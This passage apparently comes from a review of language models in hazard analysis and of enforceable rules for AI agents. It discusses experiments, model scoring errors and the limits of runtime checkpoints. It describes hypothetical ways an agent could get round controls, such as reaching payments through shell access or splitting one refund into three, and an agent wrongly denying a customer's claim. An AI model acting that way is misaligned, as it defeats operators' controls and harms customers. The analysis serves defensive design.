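Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults, such as invented standards and overconfident verdicts. They ran each request three times under five sets of instructions and scored the 300 answers from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe). The mean score was 1.03 with no principles in the prompt, 1.05 with a general set of principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models, and 1.85 with the 21 tool principles. The share of requests with fully safe answers rose from 10% to 80%. Adding the governance principles made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because they mostly concern record-keeping.

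The team wrote both the principles and the scoring rules, and the requests targeted faults that the principles forbid. The experiment therefore shows that specific instructions work better than general ones, but not that the assistant finds the right hazards.

In another test, pairs of models used the assistant to analyse its own design. A program then searched the results for wording that matched each principle.

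| Pair of models | Tool principles matched, of 21 | Governance principles matched, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 | 3 |

Tetteh and colleagues conclude that a capable model can recover the principles from the tool's design alone. But the models' prompt contained all 29 principles, and seven of the eight governance principles name an unsafe control action to report. The same objection applies to the second tool, a code-review assistant, on which the Claude pair again matched all eight.

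The runs without any principles in the prompt are better evidence. Over three such runs, the GPT pair matched an average of 4.7 governance principles, compared with 3.0 when the prompt contained the full set. So the hazards do seem to come from analysing this kind of tool. An earlier run had suggested that all eight principles appeared only with the full set, but that result disappeared when the team repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

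As a check, the GPT pair also analysed a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system with the full set of principles, and matched none of the eight governance principles. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the measure separates AI tools from hardware. Their appendix weakens this claim, because Claude Sonnet 4 matched an average of 3.7 of the eight on the infusion pump. Its analyses were also much longer than GPT-4o's, which gave the search program more words to match.

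No safety engineers have scored the assistant's output, and Tetteh and colleagues call this the most important check still missing.

### What AI-written worksheets get wrong

Two other studies did compare AI-written worksheets with experts' work. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments. All four models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid, meaning they made sense as accident scenarios. Most of the safeguards were procedures for people to follow, which are usually weaker than changes to the equipment.

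Hazard analyses reuse the same vocabulary, so a worksheet can resemble an expert's and still be wrong. For example, a scenario in which high pressure bursts the wrong vessel shares nearly all its words with the correct scenario. This is also a reason to distrust the word searches in the assistant's tests.

The models in the HAZOP study, such as GPT-4o, are old, but newer ones have a related weakness. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry, all about unintended acceleration, and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. Engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether people could avoid the harm, and a standard table turns the three ratings into a risk class. When given examples, the models identified the people at risk almost perfectly. But the best score for the risk class was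 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that counts rare classes as much as common ones.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning first often made the ratings worse. The share of hazardous cases they put in the lowest class, which needs no special safety measures, rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that a rating is right.

Language models can still add useful rows. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, applied four of them to the Radiation Planning Assistant, an AI system that outlines organs and plans radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed it twice. The models suggested 190 failure modes, and the team removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, which left 79 new ones. By the experts' scores, three passed the high-risk threshold, a risk priority number of 125:

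- Staff skip a quality check because they assume that the software has done it (360).
- Each person silently leaves the responsibility to someone else (256).
- Nobody has the job of checking the outlines (192).

Clinicians at two hospitals in South Africa found these risks plausible but said their own procedures already made them less likely. No comparison group spent the extra time working without the models, so the study can't show whether people would have found the same failures on their own.

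The models' scores were much less useful than their ideas. Their mean risk priority number was 110, compared with 36 from the experts, although Nair and colleagues inflated the gap by keeping the higher score whenever they merged duplicates. The order of the failures matters more than the average, and the models' ranking agreed with the experts' at 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Nair and colleagues call this "modest agreement", but a hospital that worked down the models' list would have tackled the wrong failures first.

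### How a draft can narrow the analysis

A careful reviewer can spot errors in an AI-generated draft, but *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that a plausible draft does more damage by keeping the reviewer from considering hazards it omits. The engineer thinks in the draft's categories and spends time checking its entries that could have gone to looking for new hazards. An engineer who thinks of a hazard that isn't in the draft may doubt it and drop it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

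Siddique gives the example of an engineer who would find 85% of the hazards alone and an AI assistant that would find 65%. If the assistant writes the draft and the engineer reviews it, together they find 68%, less than the engineer alone. If the engineer works first and the assistant then looks for gaps, they find 90%. Siddique says he chose these inputs for illustration and that nobody has measured them in safety work.

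The comparison also cuts working time by 40% for the reviewer but not for the engineer who works first, although Siddique's definitions apply time pressure to both. With the same cut, working first finds about 67%, no better than reviewing a draft. With full time for both, working first finds 90% and reviewing finds 70%. On these assumptions, changing the order helps only if managers leave the engineer enough time.

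Tetteh and colleagues' assistant writes the first draft. Its principles include inviting additions and challenges, but by then the engineer has already read the draft. Nair's team worked in the safer order, since the experts had completed their earlier analyses before anyone used a language model, and they agreed on their own scores without looking at the models' scores. An engineer could use the STPA assistant similarly by drawing the control diagram and listing the hazards before seeing any AI output. The code would then create its rows from the engineer's diagram, and the model could suggest missing controllers.

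### What enforceable rules leave out

Enforceable rules work best on actions and records. Software can check which tools an agent calls, in what order, how often and with what amounts. If the data is labeled correctly, software can also check where it goes.

Rules about the order of calls don't protect data by themselves. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes software that stops an agent from taking steps out of order or using one approval twice. It doesn't cover permitted calls that leak a password in their arguments. The calendar agent's email was this kind of permitted call, so Doshi and colleagues also needed the privacy specification.

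A rule also applies only to actions that pass through the checkpoint. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) states this limit on its own guarantee. If the shop gave its refund agent shell access, the agent might reach the payment system without calling the refund tool.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) criticizes rules derived from an STPA because analysts must list the hazards while they design the system. It proposes checking each action against a policy and the current state of the system before the action takes effect. Checking the current state helps, for instance by showing that an employee has already paid a refund, but whoever writes the policy can still overlook the same hazards.

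Blocking an action can also leave a legitimate task unfinished. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that look for another permitted way to finish. This makes strict rules more practical, but a persistent agent may find a route that the rule writers overlooked, such as splitting one large refund into three small ones.

The largest gap is harmful text that triggers no tool call. Suppose the refund agent wrongly tells a customer that the policy doesn't cover her broken lamp. She loses 40 dollars, but the agent breaks none of the rules in the four tiers, because it looks up her own order, pays nothing and reveals nobody's data. A checkpoint on the reply wouldn't help much, because the software can check the recipient but has no label that marks a sentence as false.

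The shop can narrow this gap by requiring the agent to end every conversation with a tool call that records the outcome and the policy clause behind it, so that a refusal also becomes an action. Software could then reject calls that cite a nonexistent clause, count the refusals and send a sample of them to an employee. Only the employee could tell whether the clause applied to the lamp.
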